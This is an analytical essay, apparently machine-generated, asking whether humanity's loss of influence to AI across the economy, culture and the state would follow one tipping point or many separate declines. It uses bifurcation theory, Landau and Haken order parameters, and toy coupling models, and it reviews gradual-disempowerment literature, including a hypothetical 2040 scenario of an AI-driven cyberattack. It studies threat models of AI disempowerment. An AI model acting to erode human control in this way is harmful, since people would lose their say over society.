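# Whether human influence over society has a single order parameter

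## The question and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence could take away most of humanity's say in how society runs without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which examines three large societal systems, or domains: the economy, culture and the state. Human influence is the degree to which what humans want and do shapes outcomes in these domains. They argue that steady improvements in AI could erode this influence in all three, because firms, governments and individuals would each find it worthwhile to hand one more task to a machine. The argument doesn't assume a malicious AI or a sudden jump in capability.

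Some large physical systems, when close to changing from one state to another, have a single slow variable that all the others follow. Physicists call it an order parameter. Human influence over society might have one too, in which case it could hold up for a long time and then fail in every domain together. Or "human influence" might be a convenient name for many separate things, each declining at its own pace.

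### Influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which humans keep the three domains roughly in line with what they want. Explicit influence is what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company, choosing one product over another, or deciding what schools teach. Implicit influence exists because all three domains have always needed human labour and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

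In the economy, employers pay workers because they need them, and workers' spending creates demand for things that people want. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes and recruits its soldiers and officials from among them has reasons to educate them and keep them tolerably content, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. The safeguard in culture is cruder. Ideas and practices have always needed people to carry them, so a practice that ruined its community tended to vanish with it.

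If AI can supply labour and thought, humans lose their implicit influence and, with it, much of their explicit influence. A strike, for example, has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with software. The loss could also be hard to notice, because people might grow richer in absolute terms while their influence over economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". They use "absolute disempowerment" for the worse case, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy.

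This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. It includes no model of how human influence as a whole changes over time, and it doesn't specify the shape of the decline. Kulveit and colleagues do list, among their open research questions, what the "key thresholds or tipping points in these systems" are beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Their wording implies that such points exist, but not whether a single threshold covers all domains or each domain has its own.

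### One equation and its vocabulary

The vocabulary for thresholds comes from the theory of dynamical systems, and a single equation is enough to introduce it:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state variable, the quantity being tracked, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The control parameter, m, is an outside condition that changes slowly and alters how x behaves. For illustration, x could be human influence and m some margin that shrinks as AI capability grows. This is a toy model, and Kulveit and colleagues do not propose anything like it. Even putting a number on human influence is hard to justify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a range from 0 to 1 for effective human agency, but only as a shorthand, "not a calibrated scale".

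An equilibrium is a value at which x stops changing. When m is positive, there are two, √m and −√m. If x is slightly above √m, then x² exceeds m, so the right-hand side is negative and x falls back. If x is slightly below √m, it rises back, so √m is stable. Near −√m, x moves away from the equilibrium instead. Once x drops below −√m it keeps falling, so −√m is the lower boundary of the region from which x can return to √m.

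How fast does x return? Suppose a small disturbance u moves it off the stable state, so that x = √m + u. Substituting this into the equation gives

du/dt = −2√m·u − u²

When u is small, the last term has little effect, and the disturbance decays exponentially at the rate 2√m, which is called the recovery rate. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, and *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) both derive the same expression with a minus sign, because they report the exponent of the decay rather than its speed.

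| m | Stable state, √m | Recovery rate, 2√m | Time for a small disturbance to shrink to about 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no exponential return |

At m = 0 the two equilibria meet, and for negative m there are none. A change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria is called a bifurcation, and this one is a saddle-node, or fold, bifurcation. When m is negative, x falls without limit, or in a real society until something the equation leaves out stops the fall. Raising m back to slightly above zero does not reverse the fall if x has already dropped below the edge.

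Critical slowing down is the fall of the recovery rate towards zero as a system approaches the bifurcation. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, explain it with a ball in a well. As the sides of the well get shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after the same push. The recovery rate is useful as a warning because it has a natural zero, whereas the level of x does not. If we add 5 to every value of x in the table, the stable state goes from 6 to 5.1, which looks like a mild decline, but the recovery rates are unchanged and still drop tenfold.

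The warning comes late because the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance. When m has covered three quarters of the distance from 1 to 0, the recovery rate has only halved, so half of the slowing happens in the last quarter. Kuehn shows that in transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations the recovery rate instead falls in direct proportion to the remaining distance. When one hundredth of the distance remains, the rate is 1% of its original value, compared with 10% for the fold. The square-root law also appears in much richer models. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) found that the recovery rate in its network model grew as the 0.51 power of the distance from the bifurcation, close to the predicted 0.5. This result describes the model and is not a measurement of actual states on the way to war.

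A random shock can cause the collapse early. The gap between the stable state and the edge is 2√m, so a shock that lowers x by 0.5 does no lasting harm at m = 1 but causes collapse at m = 0.01.

The control parameter also has to change slowly compared with x. If m keeps changing instead of pausing at each value, the collapse comes a little after m passes zero, as Kuehn notes, and there may be no abrupt change at the threshold itself. If m changes quickly, a system can fail to follow its stable state and tip for that reason alone, which Dakos and colleagues list as a separate class of tipping. AI capability may not change slowly enough to qualify. Courts, parties and school systems take years to recover from a shock, and AI may well change over the same timescale or faster.

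Critical slowing down suggests that a tipping point is near but doesn't prove it. Some tipping points occur without it, according to Dakos and colleagues, and systems approaching a smooth change can show it too. *Early warning signals* (2013) presents rapid shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down as three partly overlapping circles.

### One mode, many, or a few

A society has many variables, and so it has many recovery rates. Near an equilibrium, each rate belongs to a pattern of change, such as wages, voter turnout and newspaper readership all dipping and recovering together. A collective mode is a pattern of joint change across many variables that grows or decays at a single rate.

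A general result about bifurcations makes the single-variable picture more plausible. At a saddle-node bifurcation, exactly one of the rates reaches zero, however many variables the system has, and the slow part of the motion near the threshold runs along a one-dimensional curve (the entry *Saddle-node bifurcation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the precise conditions). But the theorem does not determine which variables take part. The pattern that loses stability could involve only economic variables, in which case the economy would tip while culture and the state stayed largely the same. Human influence has a single order parameter only if that pattern substantially involves all three domains.

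One possible answer is a single collective mode, in which workers' bargaining power, voters' hold on their government and human authorship of culture would weaken together. The mode's recovery rate would fall towards zero while those of the other modes stayed well above it. The remaining variables would then follow the slow one, which researchers on self-organisation call the slaving principle. Past the threshold, human influence would give way in all domains at once.

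The opposing answer is many-dimensional drift, in which influence is lost in many areas, each at its own pace, and no collective mode loses stability. A second toy equation, dx/dt = m − x, shows the simplest version. Its only equilibrium is x = m, and its recovery rate is 1 whatever the value of m. As m falls gradually from 1 to 0, x falls with it until no influence is left. There is no threshold, and a small disturbance dies out as quickly at the end as at the beginning. If wages, elections and publishing each follow an equation of this kind, with different speeds and different values of m, the result is a drift along several dimensions.

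Both answers allow all three domains to decline during the same decades. AI capability puts pressure on the economy, culture and the state at the same time, so human influence could fall in all of them even if no domain affected the others. Kulveit and colleagues say that the incentives to replace humans will likely apply to each system independently, and that the systems may lose their alignment with human preferences at different rates, although they also expect losses in one domain to worsen losses in the next. A shared decline is therefore not enough to show a collective mode, which requires the domains to respond to a disturbance as one system.

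An irreversible loss is also consistent with both answers. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss that is "effectively irreversible". The fold has that property built in, but a drift is just as permanent if its cause never recedes, and few people expect AI capability to decline.

Intermediate answers are also possible. The economy and the state might share one mode, linked by taxes and lobbying, while culture changes independently. Or each domain might have its own fold at a different level of AI capability, which would give three thresholds and three separate episodes of slowing down. A handful of modes would still be much simpler than hundreds of unrelated trends, and there is no mathematical reason to expect one mode rather than three.

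The debate between these answers is mostly implicit, in work about other questions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a lock-in after which "human agency in all three systems decays simultaneously". This sounds like a single mode but, for the reason just given, could equally be three declines with one cause. *Memetic Capture* (2026) holds that the decline begins in culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Krook (2025) for the view that human autonomy will decline slowly and then reach a tipping point, at which humans lose control of society to AI systems. A single tipping point for all of society is a strong claim, and the other two works do not obviously share it.

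The answer determines what is worth measuring. Under a single mode, every indicator that takes part in it should recover more and more slowly from shocks. A few well-chosen data series could then stand in for the whole, and slow recovery in the labour market would also be evidence about elections. Statistical indicators can detect this slowing even when nobody can observe a clean shock. Under many-dimensional drift, recovery rates can stay steady while influence declines, so an observer who relied on them would wrongly conclude that influence was safe. The observer would instead have to track the level of influence in each domain.

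Most of the measurements Kulveit and colleagues propose are of that second sort: AI's share of GDP, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans mainly produce, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also propose tracking how changes in one domain affect the others, which is closer to what a test for a collective mode would need. Levels can also be misleading. In their simplified plot of the economy, wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

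## What makes a variable an order parameter

A permanent magnet loses its magnetism when it is heated past a critical temperature, T_c. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet. Below T_c most atoms point the same way and their effects add up, while above T_c they point in all directions and cancel out. In the 1930s the Soviet physicist Lev Landau worked out how to describe such a change with a single order parameter, here the magnetisation, without following individual atoms.

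### Landau's expansion

A system at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy, a quantity that weighs energy against disorder, is lowest. Near T_c the magnetisation ψ is small, so a short polynomial is enough to approximate the free energy per unit of volume. Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, write it as

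Φ = Φ₀ + aψ² + bψ⁴

The energy has no odd powers of ψ, because flipping every atom at once leaves it unchanged. The coefficient b is positive, and a is proportional to T − T_c, so a is positive above the critical temperature and negative below it. Equilibria lie where the slope, 2aψ + 4bψ³, is zero. Above T_c, the only equilibrium is ψ = 0. Below T_c, that point becomes a maximum, and two minima appear at ψ = ±√(−a/2b). The magnetisation therefore doubles when the temperature is four times as far below T_c.

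The simplest assumption about motion is that ψ slides downhill at a speed proportional to the slope:

dψ/dt = −Λ(2aψ + 4bψ³)

where Λ is a constant. Above T_c a small magnetisation therefore decays at the rate 2Λa, which shrinks to zero in direct proportion to the remaining distance from T_c, as in Kuehn's pitchfork bifurcation. If the symmetry between ψ and −ψ fails, the polynomial can contain a cubic term, and ψ then jumps at the transition instead of growing from zero.

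Landau's theory is right in outline, but its numbers are inaccurate very close to T_c, where fluctuations of every size contribute to the behaviour. Hohenberg and Krekhov explain that physicists needed a different method, the renormalisation group, to get accurate values there.

In a magnet it is fairly obvious which variable to use. Tolédano (2006), in *Basic ideas of Landau's theory of phase transitions*, shows how the theory picks it out when it isn't. He imagines a crystal with a positive ion at the centre of each box-shaped cell. On cooling, the ion moves off centre, and it could in principle go in any direction. The crystal's symmetry makes the two horizontal directions equivalent but leaves the vertical one different, so the lowest-order part of the free energy is

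(α₁/2)·d_z² + (α₂/2)·(d_x² + d_y²)

where d_x, d_y and d_z are the ion's displacements. The order parameter is the displacement whose coefficient vanishes and changes sign at the transition. If α₁ does so, the ion moves straight up or down; if α₂ does, it moves sideways. It doesn't move off at a slant, because that would require both coefficients to vanish together, and they do so only at one exact combination of temperature and pressure. Tolédano says that real systems do not show this coincidence.

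The same reasoning applies to human influence, but only by analogy. If the economy, culture and the state each had its own threshold and nothing linked them, all three would reach their thresholds at the same level of AI capability only by coincidence.

### Haken's laser and the slaving principle

Magnets of this kind are in thermal equilibrium, but a society depends on a constant flow of energy, materials and information. The laser is a better guide to such open systems. The physicist Hermann Haken used it as the model case for synergetics, the field he founded to study how a system's many parts produce order by acting together.

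In *Synergetics* (1980), Haken describes how a laser's light changes as the laser is pumped with more energy from outside. When the pumping is weak, the laser works like a lamp, and its atoms emit separate bursts of light at random. Above a critical pump strength, a single, regular wave suddenly replaces these bursts. The order parameter is the strength of that wave's electric field.

In a laser, the atoms produce the light wave, and the wave makes the atoms emit in step. Haken calls the wave's effect on the atoms "slaving". *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (Haken, 2017) calls the whole loop "circular causality", meaning that the parts jointly generate the order parameter that governs them.

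The same mechanism occurs in systems other than lasers. Far below the threshold, every collective mode of a system dies away after a disturbance. At the threshold, one or a few modes start to grow instead. These modes compete, and the amplitudes of those that survive are the order parameters. All the other modes still decay quickly, so each settles at a level set by the order parameters. A physicist can then describe the system with one or a few equations instead of one per atom.

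Hohenberg and Krekhov call the analogy between equilibrium systems, such as magnets, and systems far from equilibrium, such as lasers, "formal, rather than physical". The equations have the same form near the instability but may have little in common elsewhere. Hohenberg and Krekhov add that, in systems far from equilibrium, the region near the instability isn't necessarily the most interesting one.

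### Control parameters and averages

An order parameter responds to conditions, while a control parameter sets them.

| System | Control parameter | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | temperature | magnetisation |
| Laser | pump strength | field of the single wave |
| Fluid heated from below | temperature difference between bottom and top | amplitudes of the waves that form the flow pattern |

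An experimenter can raise a laser's pump power and hold it there, but the laser's own dynamics determine where the field settles. This distinction between a control parameter and an order parameter breaks down when the state of the system also changes the control parameter, which is then one more state variable. This could easily be true of AI capability, because people who still have influence can use it to slow AI development down or speed it up. Treating capability as a control parameter means assuming that this feedback is weak, or slow compared with the rest of the system.

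An order parameter is sometimes a weighted average rather than an ordinary one, with weights that match the pattern that forms. In an antiferromagnet, for example, neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions below the critical temperature. If we write +1 for up and −1 for down, a row of atoms reads +1, −1, +1, −1. The ordinary average is zero both for this row and above the critical temperature, so it doesn't reveal the transition. Physicists instead use the staggered magnetisation, which flips the sign of every second atom before averaging. It is zero in the disordered state and 1 in this row.

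A second difference is that an order parameter's current value must at least approximately determine its future values, which isn't true of most averages. Suppose x decays at rate 1 and y decays independently at rate 10, and we follow their mean. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.18 in one unit of time. If x starts at 0 and y at 1, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.00002 in the same time. The mean's current value is therefore not enough to predict its later value. A composite index is one number computed by a chosen rule from several indicators, such as wages and voter turnout. Such an index can be built from any set of indicators, so building one is no evidence that human influence behaves as a single variable.

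### Reducing two variables to one

A pair of equations shows how slaving works, and how it fails:

du/dt = Lu − us

ds/dt = −Gs + u²

When u is small, it grows at the rate L. As u grows, it increases s, which slows u's growth. Without u, s would decay at the rate G. In a laser, u would be the field and s the amount by which the field has drained the atoms' stored energy. L is the control parameter, and it crosses zero at the laser threshold.

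If G is large, s adjusts almost at once. It settles where its own rate of change is close to zero, which gives s ≈ u²/G. Substituting this into the first equation leaves

du/dt = Lu − u³/G

The reduced equation no longer contains s. It has the same form as Landau's, with L replacing −2Λa and 1/G replacing 4Λb. For positive L, it has a stable state at u = √(GL), where small disturbances die away at the rate 2L. The full system has an equilibrium at the same u, with s = L.

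To check this against the full system, let p and q be small deviations of u and s from the equilibrium. Keeping only the terms that are linear in them gives

dp/dt = −√(GL)·q

dq/dt = 2√(GL)·p − Gq

Solutions of the form e^(λt) exist when λ² + Gλ + 2GL = 0, so

λ = [−G ± √(G² − 8GL)]/2

The recovery rates are these values with the sign reversed.

| L | G | Recovery rates of the full system | Rate from the reduced equation |
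|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.204 and 9.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.276 and 0.724 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05, with oscillation | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00204 and 0.0980 | 0.002 |

With G = 10, one rate is 48 times the other, so the fast part of a disturbance dies out almost immediately. The reduced equation then predicts the slow part to within about 2%. With G = 1, the rates are much closer, and its prediction is more than a quarter too low.

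With G = 0.1, the expression under the root is negative. The eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.13i, so the system spirals back to equilibrium, as it does whenever G is less than 8L. One turn takes about 47 units of time, and the disturbance shrinks to roughly 9% of its size in that time. No single variable describes this motion. By the first equation, u rises when s is below L and falls when s is above it, so the same value of u can occur on the way up and on the way down.

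In the last row, s adjusts as slowly as in the row above (G = 0.1 in both), but the reduction works again because L is a hundred times smaller, which puts the system much closer to its threshold. As L shrinks, the slow rate shrinks with it while the fast rate stays near G, so the two timescales separate. The slower the other variables are, the closer the system has to be to the threshold for the reduction to work. If courts, schools and parties take decades to adjust, human influence could have a single order parameter only within a narrow range around the threshold, and might oscillate outside it.

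### What the centre manifold theorem guarantees

The centre manifold theorem generalises this reduction. Roberts (1997), in *Low-dimensional modelling of dynamical systems*, splits it into three results. First, near an equilibrium where some recovery rates are zero, there is a curved surface, the centre manifold, with one dimension for each zero rate, and motion that starts on this surface stays on it as long as it remains near the equilibrium. Second, every trajectory that stays near the equilibrium approaches some trajectory on the surface exponentially fast. Third, one can approximate the surface as closely as one likes near the equilibrium, usually with a power series. Roberts notes that the variables marking a position on the surface are often called order parameters.

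*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) writes the surface as y = h(x), where x stands for the slow variables and y for the fast ones. This equation expresses the slaving principle. In the example above, h(u) is approximately u²/G. By a result in *Kernel methods for center manifold approximation* (2020), the full system's equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if the reduced system's equilibrium is.

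Roberts's own example is a close relative of the pair above:

dx/dt = −xy

dy/dt = −y + x² − 2y²

All the trajectories he plots reach the curve y = x² after roughly 2 units of time. They then move along it according to dx/dt = −x³, which is much slower than exponential decay.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The system must be at a bifurcation or close to one. In its basic form the theorem requires rates of exactly zero. Roberts relaxes this by treating the control parameter as an extra variable that never changes, which extends the result to nearby parameter values.
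- There must be a timescale gap, so that all the other recovery rates stay above some positive minimum.
- Disturbances must be small enough for the system to stay near the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't specify how small, and Roberts thinks that the region can be quite large in practice.
- The equations have to be reasonably smooth and must not change over time. Outside forcing pushes a system off the surface, and Roberts warns that the reduced model can be very sensitive to forcing that cruder methods would ignore.

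These would all be hard to verify for a society. Wars and financial crises are large disturbances, and AI capability is an outside force that keeps changing.

Even if all the conditions held, the theorem could not show that a bifurcation exists, because it assumes one. Somebody has to find the zero recovery rate first, from known equations or an experiment. Landau's theory has the same limitation. Tolédano describes the existence of a transition as an experimental fact from which the theory begins. For human influence, there is no accepted set of equations, and nobody has observed a transition.

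A recovery rate can also keep falling without ever reaching zero. Let c be a control parameter that only increases, and replace L in the example by −1/(1 + c). The state u = 0 then has a recovery rate of 1 at c = 0, 0.1 at c = 9 and 0.01 at c = 99. As c increases, the timescale gap widens and s follows u more closely, but the system never reaches a threshold.

A timescale gap does not require a bifurcation either. *Reduction Methods in Climate Dynamics* (2022) describes a related technique, slow manifold reduction, which relies on the gap between fast and slow variables. Suppose x follows the drift equation dx/dt = m − x, and a faster variable y tracks it according to dy/dt = 100(x − y). The recovery rates are 1 and 100 at every value of m, so y stays very close to x, and both decline with m without any threshold. A society like this would have one leading variable, and a few good indicators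 could stand in for the rest, but no slowdown in recovery would warn of its decline. This case falls between the two answers usually contrasted in this debate.

### When one number is not enough

Many order parameters have more than one component. The magnetisation of a planar magnet can point anywhere in a plane, so it has two components, as does the order parameter of superfluid helium. An isotropic magnet needs three. In all of these, the free energy depends on the size of the order parameter but not on its direction. A change in the size of the magnetisation decays, but a rotation of the whole magnetisation does not, because the free energy is the same in the new direction. The recovery rate for rotation is zero at every temperature below T_c, even far from the transition, so zero recovery from one kind of disturbance need not mean that a threshold is near.

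Patterns in fluids can need several order parameters too. A pan of fluid heated from below can form a honeycomb of cells, which Haken attributes to three order parameters, each governing one plane wave. He also points out that a few order parameters can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to an entirely different course. Even a society with only three order parameters might therefore be impossible to forecast.

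Spin glasses are harder to reduce to a single variable. A classic example is copper with a small amount of manganese mixed in. Some pairs of manganese spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways. These pairs are arranged irregularly, and no configuration gives every pair its lowest energy. When the alloy is cooled, each spin freezes in its own direction. The magnetisation is zero both before and after freezing, so it can't distinguish the two states. The staggered magnetisation can't either, because its weights come from a repeating pattern and the frozen spins have none.

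Edwards and Anderson proposed a way around this in the 1970s. They averaged each atom's direction over time, squared the result, and then averaged over atoms. Atoms frozen at +1 and −1 both contribute 1, while an atom that keeps flipping contributes 0. This number shows whether the atoms are frozen, but not which of the possible frozen states the material is in. The best-understood model has a great many such states that no symmetry connects. Giorgio Parisi showed that that model's order parameter has to be a whole function, which describes how similar pairs of frozen states are. Physicists still disagree about whether real, three-dimensional spin glasses need such a function.

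### When there is no transition

Some very large changes involve no transition. Below water's critical temperature, about 374 °C, boiling abruptly turns liquid water into steam, which is much less dense. Hohenberg and Krekhov give the difference between the two densities as the order parameter. Above the critical temperature there is only one phase, so there is no difference. An engineer can turn liquid water into steam without boiling it by compressing it, heating it past 374 °C, letting the pressure drop and cooling it again. The density falls smoothly by a large factor, and a single number describes it throughout.

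A constant outside push can smooth out a threshold in a similar way. Landau's equation in its simplest form, with a push h added, is

dψ/dt = Lψ − ψ³ + h

| L | State, h = 0 | Recovery rate, h = 0 | State, h = 0.1 | Recovery rate, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| −0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 2.29 |

Without the push, the recovery rate reaches zero at L = 0 and a new state branches off. With the push, the system moves continuously from 0.10 to 1.05, and its recovery rate falls to about half its starting value near L = −0.26 before rising again. Two more equilibria appear at about L = 0.41, but they are well away from the state the system occupies.

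Landau's sharp threshold requires that the system have no preferred direction. Human influence almost certainly has one, since the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe all favour handing tasks to machines. A fold is still possible under this one-sided push, because it needs no symmetry. A smooth transition is also possible, as in the last two columns, where recovery slows by half well before most of the change has happened and no tipping point follows.

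## The case for a single collective mode

Human influence has a collective mode only if a loss of influence in the economy, culture or the state causes losses in the other two. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect this.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the domains cannot be relied on to keep each other in check, because the links between them can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so if companies stopped serving people, voters could respond with new laws. But the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes, and states have seized their citizens' property and used their control of information to make this look legitimate.

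AI could turn such links into a feedback loop. A company that replaces its workers with AI has a reason to lobby for rules that favour replacement and to promote a culture that welcomes it. If it succeeds, it earns more and can lobby harder.

Defending one domain can also weaken another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose automation takes away most people's wages, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they lose political influence because they now depend on the government's payments and it no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a state that protects culture by deciding which AI-made content people may see gains power over how they understand the world. Giving voters more control over the state, in turn, leaves it more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions.

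Rising AI capability puts pressure on every domain at once. Firms that don't insist on human oversight outcompete firms that do, and states fear falling behind their rivals. A government may prefer AI systems it can control to human officials, because those systems don't build power bases of their own. Some people are already trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI. The pressure can begin before the technology exists, since workers and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

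### From reinforcement to a shared mode

A toy model, again not theirs, shows what these arguments could add up to. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be small deviations of human influence from its equilibrium in the economy, culture and the state. For the economy,

du₁/dt = −r·u₁ + k(u₂ + u₃)

and the equations for the other two have the same form. Here r is the rate at which each domain would recover by itself, and k is the coupling, the effect that a change in one domain has on another.

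If all three domains dip by the same amount, the dip decays at the rate r − 2k, because each domain drags on the other two. If one domain gains what another loses, the difference decays at the rate r + k. Suppose that k stays at 0.1 and that AI capability lowers r, by making human work and consent less necessary:

| Recovery rate of each domain by itself, r | Recovery from a shared dip | Recovery when one domain gains what another loses |
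|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

At r = 0.2 the shared pattern stops recovering, although each domain would still recover on its own. Someone who studied the three domains separately would therefore conclude that all of them were stable. The timescales also separate. The two rates are close in the first row, but by the third row differences between the domains die away four times as fast as the shared dip. Near the threshold, the size of the shared dip is therefore an order parameter in the full sense.

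All of this depends on the sign of k. If checks and balances work, a loss in one domain strengthens human influence elsewhere, and k is negative. With k = −0.1, a shared dip recovers at the rate r + 0.2, faster than any domain would recover alone. The first pattern to lose stability is then one in which one domain gains what another loses. Human influence might move from the economy to the state, for example, but it would not collapse in every domain at once.

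The arguments about lobbying and shifted burdens show that k can be positive, but not that it is positive on balance. The tobacco example is evidence for both signs, because many governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers. That is a reason to think the sign could change as AI advances, but not that it already has.

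### Eroded resilience and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adds a threshold to the argument. Kasirzadeh proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. Most writing on existential risk from AI, she observes, instead describes a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources.

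She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

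This resembles a shock tipping a system that is already close to a fold. Kasirzadeh also argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate, so each new disruption is more likely to reinforce existing instability than to resolve it. This roughly describes a falling recovery rate.

The scenario is a thought experiment, though, and its trigger is simultaneous blackouts on three continents. Those would devastate even a resilient society, so it is hard to tell how much of the catastrophe comes from lost resilience. The scenario also ends with civilisation breaking down, whereas human influence could disappear from a society that runs smoothly. Kasirzadeh analyses the economic, political and military systems but does not treat culture as a separate system.

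Kasirzadeh's account of how disruptions spread fits a single mode less well than her account of the collapse does. A superintelligence could reach every part of society, but ordinary AI systems typically affect particular clusters of subsystems, and the damage spreads between them along "selective pathways". She leaves open whether such a society might have several partly connected modes. She mentions that catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps under gradual change, suits the subject but is too technical to apply in detail, and she leaves locating the thresholds to other work.

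### Decay in three systems together

Subramanyam Sahoo comes closest to claiming a single mode in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Sahoo starts with governments that let AI systems direct their attention to whatever provokes the most outrage. Money and staff go to visible crises, and the experts who might have prevented the next one leave. Officials then understand less and delegate more, which erodes their expertise further. Meanwhile, the values built into the AI systems at the start become harder to change.

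The damage spreads because people with less economic power pay for fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities. Governments then find it harder to regulate companies, and people gradually lose the values that might have led them to resist. Sahoo's proposed remedies include "firewalls" between the domains, such as capital controls, limits on corporate political speech, and cultural institutions that neither the state nor business controls. In the toy model, these would lower k. Cutting every link at r = 0.2 would raise the shared dip's recovery rate from 0 to 0.2.

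Sahoo also gives a formal model of how human capacity, C, changes from one year to the next:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

C is the capacity of human institutions to contest and modify what AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions they have delegated, which grows as C shrinks. The constant δ is 0.08, and α is 0.09 in years when the capacity goes unused. In other years the α term disappears. C therefore falls by 17% a year if institutions delegate every decision and never use their capacity. Sahoo estimates that the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away with these values, and 8 to 50 years away with others.

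This model can't support the claim that all three systems decay together, because it has only one variable. Sahoo describes the links between the economy, culture and the state in prose but leaves them out of the equation. The equation also has no term that lets capacity grow. At best, C stays constant, so even a small loss is permanent and the recovery rate is zero from the start. Sahoo calls the system bistable, and it does have two possible outcomes if institutions with enough capacity delegate nothing. But it has no healthy state that recovers from shocks and could later lose its stability, which would require a term for rebuilding expertise.

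Sahoo offers the US federal budget as evidence. Spending that the paper classifies as prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and didn't return to its old level when the economy recovered from the 2008 crisis. The paper equates the first figure with about 86% of total federal spending, which can't be right, since the total that year was around $2.7 trillion. Perhaps the percentage refers to prevention and crisis spending combined. Even with correct figures, a lasting cut could result from a lasting political preference as easily as from crossing a threshold, and one government's budget can't show whether its economy and culture were losing influence together.

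### Public opinion as an order parameter

Physicists have applied order parameters to society. Haken gave language and public opinion as examples. A child learns the language it is born into and then helps keep it in use by speaking it, so the speakers and the language sustain each other, much as the atoms and the light wave do in a laser.

Weidlich and Haag (1983), in *Concepts and models of a quantitative sociology*, turned this idea into equations. They modelled opinion formation, migration, investment, and competition between societies using the master equation, which tracks how the probability of each possible state of a population changes over time. *A Mathematical Model for Attitude Formation by Pair Interactions* describes the opinion model, in which people change their attitudes with a certain probability per unit of time.

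In a simple version, everyone holds one of two opinions. Let x be the share of people with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that x is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first. A person switches to the first opinion at the rate νe^(κx), and to the second at the rate νe^(−κx). The constant ν sets the overall pace, and κ measures how strongly people follow the majority. In a large population, x then changes on average according to

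dx/dt = ν[(1 − x)e^(κx) − (1 + x)e^(−κx)]

Near an even split, this reduces to dx/dt = −2ν(1 − κ)x. The recovery rate is ν when κ is 0.5, 0.2ν when κ is 0.9, and zero when κ reaches 1. Above κ = 1, an even split is unstable, and chance determines which opinion wins. The population settles at about 75% against 25% when κ is 1.1, and at about 93% against 7% when κ is 1.5. A slight increase in people's tendency to conform is enough to produce these majorities, even if nobody has gained a better reason to hold either view.

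Many small individual choices can tip a whole society without a plan or a leader. The model is the best precedent for a single collective mode, but it gives less support than it seems to. It has one order parameter because everyone in it chooses between the same two options under the same pressure, and it does not test whether wages, elections and newspapers would move together.

The empirical evidence is mixed. Researchers have used regression to estimate the migration model's parameters from real data, so such equations can describe how people move between regions, but fitting migration flows is easier than predicting a transition. For opinion models, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) write in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* that standardised comparison with empirical data "is still lacking", more than forty years after Weidlich and Haag's book.

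### What the view has to assume

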